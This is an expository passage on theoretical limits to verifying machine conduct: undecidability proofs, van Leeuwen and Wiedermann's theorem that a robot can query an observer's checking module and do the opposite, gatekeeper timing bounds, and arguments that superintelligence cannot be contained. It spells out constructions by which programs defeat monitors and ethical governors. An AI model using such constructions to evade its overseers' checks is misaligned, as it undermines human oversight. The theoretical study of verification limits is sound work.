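The theorem would be false without regularity. The property "does not move before step 100" is non-trivial, because an idle robot satisfies it and a robot that moves immediately does not. It is not regular, because a run in which the robot first moves at step 50 violates it, but adding 60 idle steps at the start delays the first move to step 110, and the run then complies. The property is nevertheless decidable. Only the first 99 cycles matter, each has finitely many possible inputs, and each finishes within a known number of instructions. If every input sequence can occur, the observer can simulate the robot on all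 sequences of 99 inputs and check whether it ever moves. This procedure always stops with the right answer, though it might be impractical, since even two possible inputs per cycle give 2⁹⁹ sequences, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

An irregular property can also be undecidable. "A delivers at least one tray" is irregular, because a robot that idles forever violates it, while a robot that delivers a tray and then idles forever satisfies it. An observer cannot decide this property in general, because a robot that idles until some machine halts and then delivers a tray complies exactly when the machine halts.

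Whether "ethical" and "legal" are regular properties depends on the rules, though Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say it is easy to see that they are. Standing rules, which apply in the same way at any time, tend to be regular, but rules about what a robot must do when first switched on may not be. If the law required every robot to test its brakes within ten seconds of starting, a robot that idled forever would break the law, while one that tested its brakes and then idled forever might not. "Legal" would then be irregular and the theorem would not apply to it directly, though the observer would still face the same difficulty with the law's standing rules.

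### Which side an observer can confirm

The 2022 theorem applies only to properties that are sets of runs, so it does not cover hyperproperties such as secrecy. It also does not settle whether an observer can at least confirm violations. Pérez-Acle addresses both points for a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper has three separate requirements. Prohibition means the program never performs a forbidden operation. Confidentiality means it publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. Response means it eventually gives a valid answer to every request.

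A gatekeeper can confirm any violation of a prohibition by running the program until the violation occurs, but it cannot confirm compliance in general. For confidentiality and response, it has no general way to confirm either violations or compliance. The proof of each impossibility uses a program that simulates a machine T and complies or not depending on whether T halts. A procedure that could confirm the verdict that holds when T never halts could also confirm that T never halts, which no procedure can do for every such machine.

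| Requirement | What the program does | If T never halts, the program | So no general procedure can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Performs the forbidden operation if T halts | Complies | Compliance |
| Confidentiality | Publishes the secret bit if T halts | Complies, since it publishes nothing | Compliance |
| Confidentiality | Publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0; if the secret is 1, publishes 0 only if T halts | Violates, since it publishes 0 in one case and nothing in the other | Violation |
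| Response | On request number n, simulates n steps of T; answers unless T has halted by then | Complies | Compliance |
| Response | Answers only if T halts | Violates | Violation |

In the result for leaks, Pérez-Acle's observer sees which values a program publishes but not when, so a program that has published nothing yet may only be slow. Finkbeiner's formula for secrecy takes timing into account. It compares the outputs at every step, where silence differs from a message, so two finite recordings can prove a violation. A robot produces an output in every cycle, even if that output is to do nothing. An observer who has A's program can therefore simulate pairs of runs that differ only in whether A is carrying morphine, and will eventually find any difference in what A sends B or when. Leaks are confirmable under this stricter requirement, which also forbids A from delaying a message because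 of its cargo.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general criterion for requirements on visible behaviour. Compliance can be confirmed exactly when a machine can generate a list of finite records such that a program complies if and only if its behaviour matches or extends one of them. The same criterion applies to violation. A finite record can establish that a program has opened the safe, and nothing the program does later can change that. No finite record can establish that a program never opens the safe, because the next step might open it, or that it answers everyone, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

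Suppose a requirement divides programs into compliant and non-compliant ones. One of these groups contains the silent program, which never visibly does anything. The gatekeeper cannot confirm that a program belongs to that group, because a program that has been silent so far may still do something that puts it in the other group. The silent program plays the same role here as the idle robot does for Wiedermann and van Leeuwen.

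Any checkable list that contains only safe programs must therefore leave some safe programs out. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one of the missing programs. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the list's checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the checker never certifies an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but uncertified. The program only needs to be slightly longer than the checker.

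Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, based on simulations of 2.2 million random programs and some self-referential ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but engineers don't write robot programs at random. Englert and colleagues also point out that a "typical" instance of the halting problem is hard to define, because the proportion of hard cases depends heavily on how the programs are encoded.

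### The same argument about advanced AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that takes a machine and an input, runs the machine on that input, and then does something that harms people. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide, for every program and input, whether harm will follow would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

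This is close to the classical proof of Rice's theorem, which also begins by simulating a machine that may never halt. If the machine never halts, HaltHarm never does anything else, so it would not be a valid robot program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's version has to simulate the machine gradually while imitating a well-behaved robot. The result about HaltHarm is stronger in another respect, because HaltHarm is a single program and only its input varies. Even for one known program, there may be no algorithm that predicts, for every possible input, whether the program will cause harm.

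To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that engineers need to reason about particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

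The ability to simulate any machine also does not by itself make harm undecidable. A robot could simulate any program it was sent but never use the results when choosing its actions, and an inspector could then judge its conduct without knowing what those programs do. The argument works only if the harmful action depends on the simulation. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, but they consider those restrictions incompatible with the open-ended problems a superintelligence would be built to solve.

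In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) suppose that a computable judge can accept or reject each output of an AI model. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model will always satisfy the judge. But designers can build models from components already proved to satisfy it. If a model always halts, they can also run the judge on every output and replace any rejected output with an acceptable one. This works for a robot only if some acceptable action is always available, which may not be true once a collision is unavoidable.

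Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for AI systems that rewrite their own programs, no algorithm can determine in general from a system's current certificate whether the system will still be safe after its next rewrite. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from the halting problem that interacting AI agents cannot be fully controlled.

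An AI verifier that may answer "don't know" avoids the contradiction but must leave some questions unanswered. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) take a verifier that never makes a false claim and construct a program that runs it to check whether the program itself always terminates. The program loops forever if the answer is "yes" and otherwise stops. In the simplest case, where the verifier is deterministic and always finishes, it cannot answer "yes", because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. The program therefore stops. People who assume that the verifier is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the verifier can never confirm it.

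### No real robot has unlimited memory

The program τₓ has to store the configuration of the machine it simulates. That configuration may grow without limit, and no real robot could keep storing it indefinitely. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede immediately after their proof that the assumption of unlimited memory is "too strong" in practice, even though modern robots may have many terabytes. They claim only that the theorem shows what kind of limits an observer may approach.

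Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's 2022 paper allows the robot itself to be small, as long as it can hand the simulation to a computer in the cloud, which reports back if the machine halts. The argument still assumes unlimited memory, but in the cloud instead of the robot. If the robot and everything it relies on have a fixed amount of memory, the halting argument no longer applies, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept.

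Melo and colleagues reply to the same objection by arguing that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one, which would itself need checking by one larger still. This suggests that verification would take a lot of computation, but it does not make the original question undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a related question, whether a safety requirement holds across all finite hardware configurations of any size, is still undecidable.

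## The bounded-memory theorem on checking one robot's instruction to another

For robots with bounded memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ask only whether the one instruction that A is about to send B is acceptable. Their second theorem, proved without the halting problem, shows that no device can always give the observer the right answer. The proof relies on robots being able to use such a device too. A could run it, see what it predicts about A's own instruction, and then send a different one.

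### Instructions in exceptional situations

The observer in this theorem has full access to both robots' programs and live data, and must be prepared for any kind of robot to join the group at any time.

A is also well informed. One robot can target another only if each knows the other is present, and the sender can then read the receiver's program, state and situation. The instruction it computes may be a suggestion, a command or nothing. Machines on the road may eventually exchange similar messages. *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024), from the engineering standards body SAE, describes a scheme in which roadside equipment prescribes how automated vehicles should merge.

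Every application of the model has a list H of exceptional situations, shared by all its robots. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a given situation is on the list. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest an operating theatre, the cabin of a spacecraft in orbit, the approach to a traffic light and the trolley problem. In each exceptional situation, a robot may choose something the observer approves of or something the observer does not.

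When B's situation is on the list of exceptional situations, the instruction that A's program computes may depend only on B's program, state and situation, not on A's own state or surroundings. In any other situation, the instruction may depend on anything in A's memory. Each program contains at most one command for targeting robots in exceptional situations and at most one for targeting robots in other situations.

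Suppose the hospital puts "junction; left clear; person three metres to the right" on its list. A program that sends "go right" once A has made a thousand deliveries would break the rule, because the delivery count is part of A's state. A program that sends "go left" to robots carrying trays and "go right" to all others would obey the rule, even if the advice is bad, because B's state records whether it is carrying a tray.

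### What the observer's device has to do

A P-module is a device that determines whether the instruction one robot sends another satisfies a property P. It may be software, hardware or something no engineer could build, but it must always answer "yes" or "no" in finite time, and its answer must always be correct by the observer's standards. It must also be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer.

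Only exceptional situations matter for the proof. Write f_X(Y, q, Z) for the instruction that program X computes when it targets a robot that runs program Y, is in state q and faces a situation Z on the list H. The sender's own state does not appear, because the rule makes it irrelevant. A P-module M then has to satisfy:

M(X, Y, q, Z) = "yes" exactly when X's sending f_X(Y, q, Z) to Y satisfies P.

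The module is feasible if the time and memory used by each call are bounded by a function of the size of its inputs. Any algorithm that always stops technically meets this definition, because there are only finitely many inputs of each size. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann intend the stricter condition that a robot can run the module within the reasonable limits of its memory.

An interaction property P is non-trivial if, in at least one situation on the list, there is one instruction that always satisfies P and another that always violates it, whichever robots send and receive them. In symbols, there are a situation Ẑ in H and instructions I₁ and I₂ such that, for all programs X and Y and every state q of the receiver:

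- if X sends I₁ to Y while Y faces Ẑ, this satisfies P;
- if X sends I₂ to Y while Y faces Ẑ, this violates P.

At the junction, I₁ is "go left" and I₂ is "go right". For the property "legal", I₂ could be a message that incites the receiver to break the law, and I₁ a message that does not.

This definition is demanding. If the hospital also had a rescue robot that ought to go to the technician, "go right" would be acceptable for that robot, so this junction could not make P non-trivial. Whether a property is non-trivial also depends on the list. If the list is empty, no interaction property is non-trivial and the theorem does not apply.

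### A robot that does the opposite

Theorem 2 is that no feasible P-module is correct for all robots, states and situations if P is a non-trivial interaction property. The proof assumes such a module exists and uses it to write a program that the module gets wrong.

1. Suppose M is a feasible P-module. Since P is non-trivial, there are a situation Ẑ on the list, an instruction I₁ that always satisfies P there, and an instruction I₂ that always violates it.
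2. Take the program of any existing robot that works within bounded memory. Change only its command for targeting robots in exceptional situations, or add one if it has none. Call the new program A.
3. When a robot running A targets some robot B, it checks whether B faces Ẑ and whether B's program is no larger than A. If either condition fails, it computes the instruction as the original program would have done.
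4. If both conditions hold, it retrieves B's program and calls M(B, B, q, Ẑ), where q is B's current state. This determines whether a robot of B's sort would send B an acceptable instruction if it were in A's place.
5. If the answer is "yes", it sends I₂. If the answer is "no", it sends I₁.
6. A is a valid robot program. The call to M finishes, so every cycle still finishes. The inputs to M are bounded by the size of A and the data A has sensed, so A still works within bounded memory. Some robot can therefore run it.
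7. Now let a robot running A target a second robot that also runs A, is in state q and faces Ẑ. Their programs are the same size, so the first robot calls M(A, A, q, Ẑ).
8. The observer makes exactly the same call to judge this encounter, and gets the same answer because M is deterministic.
9. If the answer is "yes", the first robot sends I₂, which violates P. If the answer is "no", it sends I₁, which satisfies P. M is wrong in both cases, so no such module exists.

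Suppose both delivery robots in the hospital basement run this program, and B is at the junction with the technician in the right corridor.

| Module's answer: is A's instruction acceptable? | What A sends B | What the observer thinks of that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Go right" | Unacceptable, because it directs B towards the technician |
| No | "Go left" | Acceptable, because the left corridor is clear |

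A need not cause trouble when it meets other sorts of robot. Suppose B instead runs a smaller program that tells every robot at this junction to go left. A calls the module about B's sort, gets "yes", and sends "go right". The observer then calls the module about A, and the module can correctly return "no", because A has given bad advice.

The simplest module would simulate the sender to see what instruction it computes. When A targets a robot of its own sort, the module would simulate A, which calls the module, which would simulate A again, and so on without end. The module would never answer, so it would not be a P-module. Its designer could make it guess after ten nested calls, but A would get the same final answer as the observer and do the opposite.

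### Why the proof compares program sizes

A has to retrieve B's program and pass it to the module. If B's program could be any size, A might need far more memory than its own size would justify. A therefore calls the module only for programs no larger than its own, which keeps its memory use bounded. This size limit does not affect the contradiction, because two copies of A are the same size.

Because of the rule about exceptional situations, A can leave its own state out of the call. The module's answer is about any robot of that sort in A's place, and it applies to the actual sender because the sender's state makes no difference. If A's instruction could also depend on its battery, the module might have to answer "yes" for a full battery and "no" for a low one. It would then need A's state as another input, and A and the observer would have to supply the same state.

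Because the second robot also runs A, the first robot has access to the text of its own program. The proof of the halting problem similarly runs program D on its own text. But a roadside unit that only instructs vehicles would never meet another robot like itself, so the proof as written does not cover it. The proof can be adapted if the unit has a copy of its own program. The unit could then call the module with itself as the sender and the vehicle as the receiver, and again do the opposite of what the module predicts.

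Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also assume that robots choose fairly among their commands, so every applicable command has some chance of being carried out. The encounter between two robots running A can therefore happen in practice. This matters because a module that failed only in encounters that never happened would be good enough for most purposes.

### Modules of any kind

Corollary 2 extends the result to robots without a memory limit. A can now run the module however much memory it needs, so the module no longer has to be feasible. If P is non-trivial, no P-module, feasible or not, is always correct.

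Corollary 2 goes further than the theorem proved from the halting problem, which rules out only algorithms. An imaginary device that could always determine whether a program would halt could also determine whether the robot in that earlier proof would ever start to misbehave. Corollary 2 rules out even devices that no computer could imitate, provided that robots can consult them, because its proof uses only the module's answer, however the module produces it.

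Corollary 3 applies the theorem to ethics. If an observer considers "go left" ethical and "go right" unethical, whichever robots are involved, then being ethical is a non-trivial property. So no feasible deterministic module can always correctly determine whether one robot's action toward another is ethical. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers cannot in general rely on an "ethical governor", a component meant to ensure that robots behave ethically. In a later paper, they say that their results rule out governors that keep robots from acting unethically while operating.

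That conclusion is too broad, because the proof does not show that a governor placed after A's planning step must fail. A P-module has to predict from programs and data which instruction A will send. This governor could instead read the finished instruction and block it if necessary, much as the judge described by Melo and colleagues checks each output of an AI model. A would already have chosen the instruction, so it could not change it in response.

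Corollary 3 also does not prevent engineers from verifying a particular ethical robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a model of a "consequence engine", which chooses a robot's actions by their expected effects. Model checking confirmed that the engine selects actions that keep humans from harm whenever it can. The engine ranks individuals first and then outcomes, using priorities that people set in advance. The paper acknowledges that this is too simple for many situations, such as a home where a robot must weigh privacy against the need to report something.

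### Every module fails on some robot

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that every module gets at least one robot wrong, but that robot may be different for each module.

*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) explains the same distinction for programs that test whether other programs halt. A tester that is never wrong but may answer "don't know" must fail on some program. A programmer can add the right answer for that program to the tester, but the improved tester must fail on another one. Every tester therefore fails on infinitely many programs, but for each program, some tester gives the right answer.

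An engineer could repair a P-module in a similar way. Suppose A contains a copy of module M. The engineer writes M′, which reverses M's answer whenever one robot running A targets another in situation Ẑ, and otherwise gives M's answer. M′ is right about those encounters because A still runs M and does the opposite. Somebody could then write a robot that runs M′ and does the opposite, and M′ would be wrong about that robot. The repair would fail if A called whatever module the observer was currently using, because updating the module would also change what A does.

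Despite the contradiction, A's instruction is always either acceptable or unacceptable. If a real module returns "yes", A sends "go right", which the observer can see is unacceptable. If it returns "no", A sends "go left", which is acceptable. The module is wrong in both cases. This differs from the sentence "this sentence is false", which cannot consistently be either true or false.

The argument does resemble the liar paradox, however. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's work as proven and place it in a category of results whose proofs often draw on that paradox. They conclude that results in this category "deny 100%-guarantees for security", but this is true only of a guarantee that one device can check every robot.

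There is no upper limit on the number of robots a module would get wrong, because step 2 of the proof can start from any existing robot's program. But van Leeuwen and Wiedermann do not estimate what share of robots this would be, and for the halting problem the share of hard cases varies with the programming language.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, study a common type of Turing machine whose tape has an end on one side. They describe an algorithm that correctly decides whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. This is less impressive than it sounds, because almost every program in this model soon moves the machine's head off the end of the tape, which stops the computation, and the algorithm only has to detect this. The proof does not work for machines whose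 tape is infinite in both directions.

Valmari gives an even simpler example, a version of the programming language C++ in which a program halts immediately unless its first half consists of spaces. Almost all programs in this language are easy to judge, although it can express everything that ordinary C++ can. By contrast, in languages that let a program carry densely packed data at the end of its file, every tester fails on at least a certain share of all programs up to a given size, once that size is large enough, and this minimum share is the same for every tester.

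Neither result shows how often a module would fail on robots people actually build. Engineers would have little reason to write program A except to defeat the module, so such robots might be rare unless somebody wanted to deceive the observer.

The non-triviality condition is also stricter than it needs to be, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann acknowledge that it is sufficient but not necessary. With the rescue robot present, "go right" is no longer unacceptable for every receiver, so the junction fails the definition. But the proof depends only on whether instructions between two robots running A are acceptable. If both are ordinary delivery robots, the module is still wrong about them.

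### Collisions and physical obstruction

The proof of Theorem 2 covers only instructions, although the theorem is worded in terms of any action one robot takes toward another, which seems to include driving into it. The proof shows that a module cannot judge instructions correctly, so it cannot correctly judge every kind of interaction either. The theorem does not rule out a module that judges only collisions, because such a module would not have to judge any instructions. In van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model, movement belongs to a separate class of commands that the definition of a P-module does not cover.

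The same trick can work with some movements. Suppose B is in the junction, A is waiting at the entrance, and the rule is that no robot may enter an occupied junction. A could call a module to check whether A's next move will be acceptable, then enter if the answer is "yes" and stay put if it is "no". The module would be wrong either way, just as it was about "go left" and "go right".

Turning this into a theorem would require changing the definitions. A would have to be physically able to make both the good move and the bad move. Any robot can send either of two messages, but a robot with a flat battery cannot enter the junction, and one travelling too fast cannot stop before it. Movements also usually depend on a robot's own speed, load and position, which the rule about exceptional situations does not allow. The module would therefore need A's state and situation as inputs, and A would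 have to give it the same information as the observer does.

The property would also have to concern A's move and not its result. The observer can judge a message without waiting to see what B does, but whether A collides with B also depends on how B moves. The same move by A can hit one robot and miss another that brakes in time or has already left the junction, so "A never collides with B" does not fit the definition. "A never enters an occupied junction" fits much better, though it would also forbid some harmless entries.

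Obstruction has the same problem, because it depends on whether B would otherwise have got through. An observer could replace a ban on obstruction with "A never stops in a doorway while another robot is facing it". A module for that rule might be open to the same trick, if A could move out of the way.

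## What the bounded-memory theorem assumes about the observer

The proof of Theorem 2 works because A can put the observer's question to the observer's own device and then do the opposite of what it answers. This requires that A can consult the device, that the device is small enough to run on a robot, that it gives A and the observer the same answer, and that the answer is always "yes" or "no". The observer must also be responsible for every robot that anyone could program, including A. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state these conditions but say little about what an observer could do if one of them failed, so that has to be worked out mostly from their proof or from other people's work.

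### Whether the robot can consult the device

In van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model, a robot program may call the module as a subroutine or as an oracle, meaning an outside device that takes a question and returns an answer.

Keeping the module secret would not help an observer avoid the theorem if the module is an algorithm that fits in a robot's memory, though the paper does not discuss this. The theorem covers every program that somebody could write, and one of those programs contains a copy of the module, whether or not anyone has stolen it. A would not need the same module, because any two modules that are always right by the observer's standards give the same answers.

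Secrecy can still help in practice. A programmer who has no copy of the module can only guess its output about A and will sometimes guess wrong.

No program can contain a copy of a device that is not an algorithm. Suppose the hospital's observer consults three nurses in a locked room, who always reach a verdict, and no robot can question them. A cannot find out what the nurses predict, so it cannot deliberately do the opposite, and the proof does not apply to them. They might still be wrong about A for other reasons. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann write that, given their assumptions, guarantees about robots' conduct are not verifiable "by any means", but one of those assumptions is that the robots can use the same means as the observer.

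### The same argument about people

The philosopher Michael Scriven had already used a similar argument about human choices. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a predictor and a person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. The person must meet three conditions:

- The person has at least two options and can take any of them.
- Surprising the predictor is worth more to the person than the difference between the best option and the worst.
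- The person knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies before having to choose.

If the information implied that the person would choose a certain option, the person would work this out and choose another. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. The predictor cannot avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, because the person can reproduce it. Scriven adds that the person could be a computer, since it is simple to program a computer to defy predictions. Program A is very close to that computer.

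A person who cannot reproduce the prediction can still choose at random. With n equally likely options, the predictor then has only a 1 in n chance of being right. A robot could do the same without access to the module. If A tossed an unpredictable coin to choose between "go left" and "go right", no device could predict which instruction A would send.

Scriven also points out that someone with n options can in general falsify the predictions of at most n − 1 predictors. A has only two instructions to choose from, so if two observers agree about right and wrong but their modules disagree about A, one of the modules must be right, though the observers can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

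In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. They call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time and computing power to finish, and it happens only if the person also had enough to reproduce the predictor's calculation. But how much each of them needs depends on how much the other calculates, so it may be impossible for both to finish.

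If the predictor finishes and the person does not, the person never learns the prediction and cannot defy it. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess. Reversing its prediction would not help the predictor, because the person can reproduce the reversal too and defy the final prediction.

Lewis and Richardson also consider a person who can postpone the choice for as long as the calculation takes. A predictor could take just as long. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and the person would have to be able to calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that this is possible, even in principle.

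Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a person it cannot predict, but they reject the stronger claim that there could be one person whom no predictor can predict. Their objection does not refute Theorem 2, which makes the weaker kind of claim because it provides a different troublesome robot for each module. Assuming that a feasible module exists is a version of the Compatibility Premise, since the module must finish even when a robot calls it to find out about itself. Lewis and Richardson take the contradiction to show that the premise is false, while van Leeuwen and Wiedermann take it to show that the module does not exist. Both conclusions allow for an observer who can finish the calculation when A cannot.

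### An observer with more time or memory

Every valid robot program finishes its planning step. An observer with a large enough computer can therefore simulate the planning step of any robot with limited memory and judge the instruction it produces. Suppose no robot in the hospital has more than 16 gigabytes of memory and the observer's module needs 20. If A tries to run the module, A runs out of memory and does whatever its program specifies for that case, such as sending "go left". The observer's simulation includes this failure, so its judgment is still correct.

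Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann allow that an observer with more memory than a robot might be able to check non-trivial properties. They claim only that modules for such properties, if there are any, are not feasible "at robot-scale". Extra memory does not help the observer in Corollary 2, where robots have no memory limit. It would also not be enough if A could rent a larger computer over the network, so the observer needs more memory than a robot and everything the robot can call on.

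Computer scientists know this pattern from the hierarchy theorems, which show that machines with more time or memory can answer some questions that machines with less cannot. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first one, about time, in 1965. A simplified version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a time limit f(n) that depends on the length n of a program's text, such as n² steps. Consider the question whether a program, given its own text as input, answers "yes" within f(n) steps.
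2. A machine can answer this question for any program by simulating it and counting the steps. This takes somewhat longer than f(n) steps, because simulating a program is slower than running it.
3. Suppose a machine K could always answer correctly in much less than f(n) steps. A programmer could then write a program N that runs K on whatever program text it receives and gives the opposite answer. N would also finish within f(n) steps.
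4. Run N on its own text. If K's answer is "yes", N answers "no", so K is wrong. If K's answer is "no", N answers "yes" within the limit, so K is wrong again. No such K exists.

For standard Turing machines, the gap between too little time and enough time is only about a factor of log f(n). The gap is even smaller for memory, since any amount of lower order than f(n) is too little for some question that can be answered with f(n). Steps 3 and 4 closely resemble the proof of Theorem 2. Step 2 has no counterpart in that proof, and it is the step where an observer could avoid the theorem's limit.

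More time protects the observer less reliably than more memory. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine needs only about √(t log t) units of memory. For a trillion steps, this is about six million units, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier general method, from 1975, needed about t/log t, or 25 billion. A robot with little memory might therefore be able to run a module that takes a very long time.

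The new method saves memory by recomputing parts of the work repeatedly, which can take far longer than the original computation, so it is useless to a robot that must send its instruction before B leaves the junction. So it seems that an observer who relies on extra time needs the robots to face a deadline, while one who relies on extra memory does not.

### How long an always-correct checker must take

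Pérez-Acle applies the same method of proof to a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program will perform a forbidden operation within its first T steps. The gatekeeper can always get the right answer by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. But the gatekeeper would like a checker that reads the program's text and gives the same answer sooner.

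For any always-correct checker D and any limit T, Pérez-Acle constructs a program d_T that does the following:

1. It runs D on its own text and the number T.
2. If the answer is "permitted", it performs the forbidden operation.
3. If the answer is "forbidden", it stops without doing anything.

If D answered early enough for d_T to act within T steps, D would be wrong. D must therefore use up nearly all of the time available to d_T. Let t be the number of steps D takes to judge d_T, and ℓ the length of the input it receives. Then

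c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

where g describes how much longer D takes when another program runs it, c depends on D, and c₀ is a constant. On an ordinary computer with random-access memory, g can be proportional to its argument, so t must be at least some fixed fraction of T once T is large. The theorem concerns only the worst case, and D may be much faster on most programs.

The text of d_T can be very short, because only the number T gets longer as the limit grows. A limit of a trillion steps takes 40 bits to write. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a short program is quick to check.

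Pérez-Acle concludes that, in the worst case, an always-correct checker cannot be much faster than running the program in a sandbox. The same reasoning suggests that an observer cannot always predict A's instruction well before A has computed it. This is another reason to prefer a governor that reads the finished instruction.

Similarly, a checker that is always right about programs with up to m bits of state must use more than m − c bits of memory, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. In the hospital, an always-correct observer therefore needs at least about as much memory as any robot it judges.

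Pérez-Acle also ran the construction on eight gatekeepers, testing each at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One gatekeeper simulated each program for the full limit. It correctly judged all eight programs written against it, taking one step more than the limit each time. The other seven used quicker methods, such as simulating for half the limit or searching the text for the forbidden operation, and each misjudged the program written against it at every limit.

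### A checker that tosses coins

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann require the module to be deterministic. They do not work out what happens when it can make random choices, but the calculation is short.

Suppose the module answers "yes" with probability p when asked whether A's instruction to another robot running A is acceptable. A runs its own copy of the module, with its own coin tosses, and does the opposite of what that copy answers. The observer's copy may give a different answer from A's.

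| A's copy answers | Observer's copy answers | Probability | A sends | Is the observer's copy right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | p² | "Go right" | No |
| Yes | No | p(1 − p) | "Go right" | Yes |
| No | Yes | p(1 − p) | "Go left" | Yes |
| No | No | (1 − p)² | "Go left" | No |

The observer's copy is right with probability 2p(1 − p). This equals ½ − 2(p − ½)², so it is never more than one half. A module that answers "yes" 90% of the time is right in 18% of cases. If p is 0 or 1, the module is deterministic and always wrong, as in the original proof. The best possible module for this encounter has p = ½, which is no better than ignoring A's program and tossing a fair coin.

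Running the module many times and taking the majority answer makes the observer less reliable here, although it normally makes a randomised method more reliable. This is because A can run the same procedure, and majorities push p towards 0 or 1. A can also take a majority when the observer runs the module only once. If p is 0.9 and A runs the module 101 times, the majority will almost certainly be "yes", so A will send "go right" and the observer will be right only 10% of the time.

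The coin tosses also have to be independent. One of the gatekeepers that Pérez-Acle tested flipped a coin, and it was wrong about its adversary all eight times. With independent fair coins, this would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening. The experiments used fixed random seeds, so the adversary probably got the same flips as the gatekeeper. In the hospital, an observer who can read A's live data could wait until A has run its copy, look up the result, and know what A was about to send.

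Pérez-Acle proves a more general result about randomness. If a randomised checker gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds for every program, there is also a deterministic checker that is always right. The deterministic checker tries every possible sequence of coin tosses, in order of increasing length, until one answer accounts for more than half of the probability. Coin tosses therefore cannot make an undecidable question decidable. But there are 2ˢ sequences of s tosses, so the deterministic checker may be far too slow for a robot, and this result alone does not extend Theorem 2 to randomised modules, although the calculation with p does.

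### A checker that may answer "not proved"

A P-module is not allowed to answer "I don't know", but a checker that can, such as Panigrahy and Sharan's verifier, avoids the contradiction. If A's copy of such a checker answers "not proved" and A then sends "go left", the observer's copy has also answered "not proved", which is unhelpful but not false. A checker that never gives a false answer is called sound.

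Sound checkers can even establish useful facts about robots that check each other. Suppose A and B belong to rival contractors, and each can send the other a warning that takes one minute to prepare and saves the receiver two. Both gain a minute if both send warnings, but each saves a minute by sending nothing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in classical game theory two self-interested players who meet only once will both send nothing.

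The result can change if the players are programs that can read each other's text, as the robots in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model can. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, in which each program cooperates exactly when the other program's text is identical to its own. Neither contractor could then do better by switching programs, because the other robot would stop cooperating. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. But if one contractor adds even a comment to the code, the texts no longer match and both robots send nothing.

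Bárász and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem with programs that look for a proof of cooperation instead of a matching text, but their programs were logical idealisations that no computer could run. Critch's FairBot is a version that computers can run. It searches all proofs of up to k characters for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that fails to cooperate in return, so nobody can exploit it.

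It is natural to expect that two FairBots will never cooperate, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got the answer wrong at first. In fact the two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. Ignoring the limit on length, the argument is:

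1. If P is provable, both FairBots will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. This follows from their code, so the system can prove it.
2. There is a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences.
3. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P is true" is provable as well. The system can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof of S. Together these give a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
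4. By step 1, it follows that if S is provable, then P is true. But this is just what S states, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, step 4 gives P. The two FairBots cooperate.

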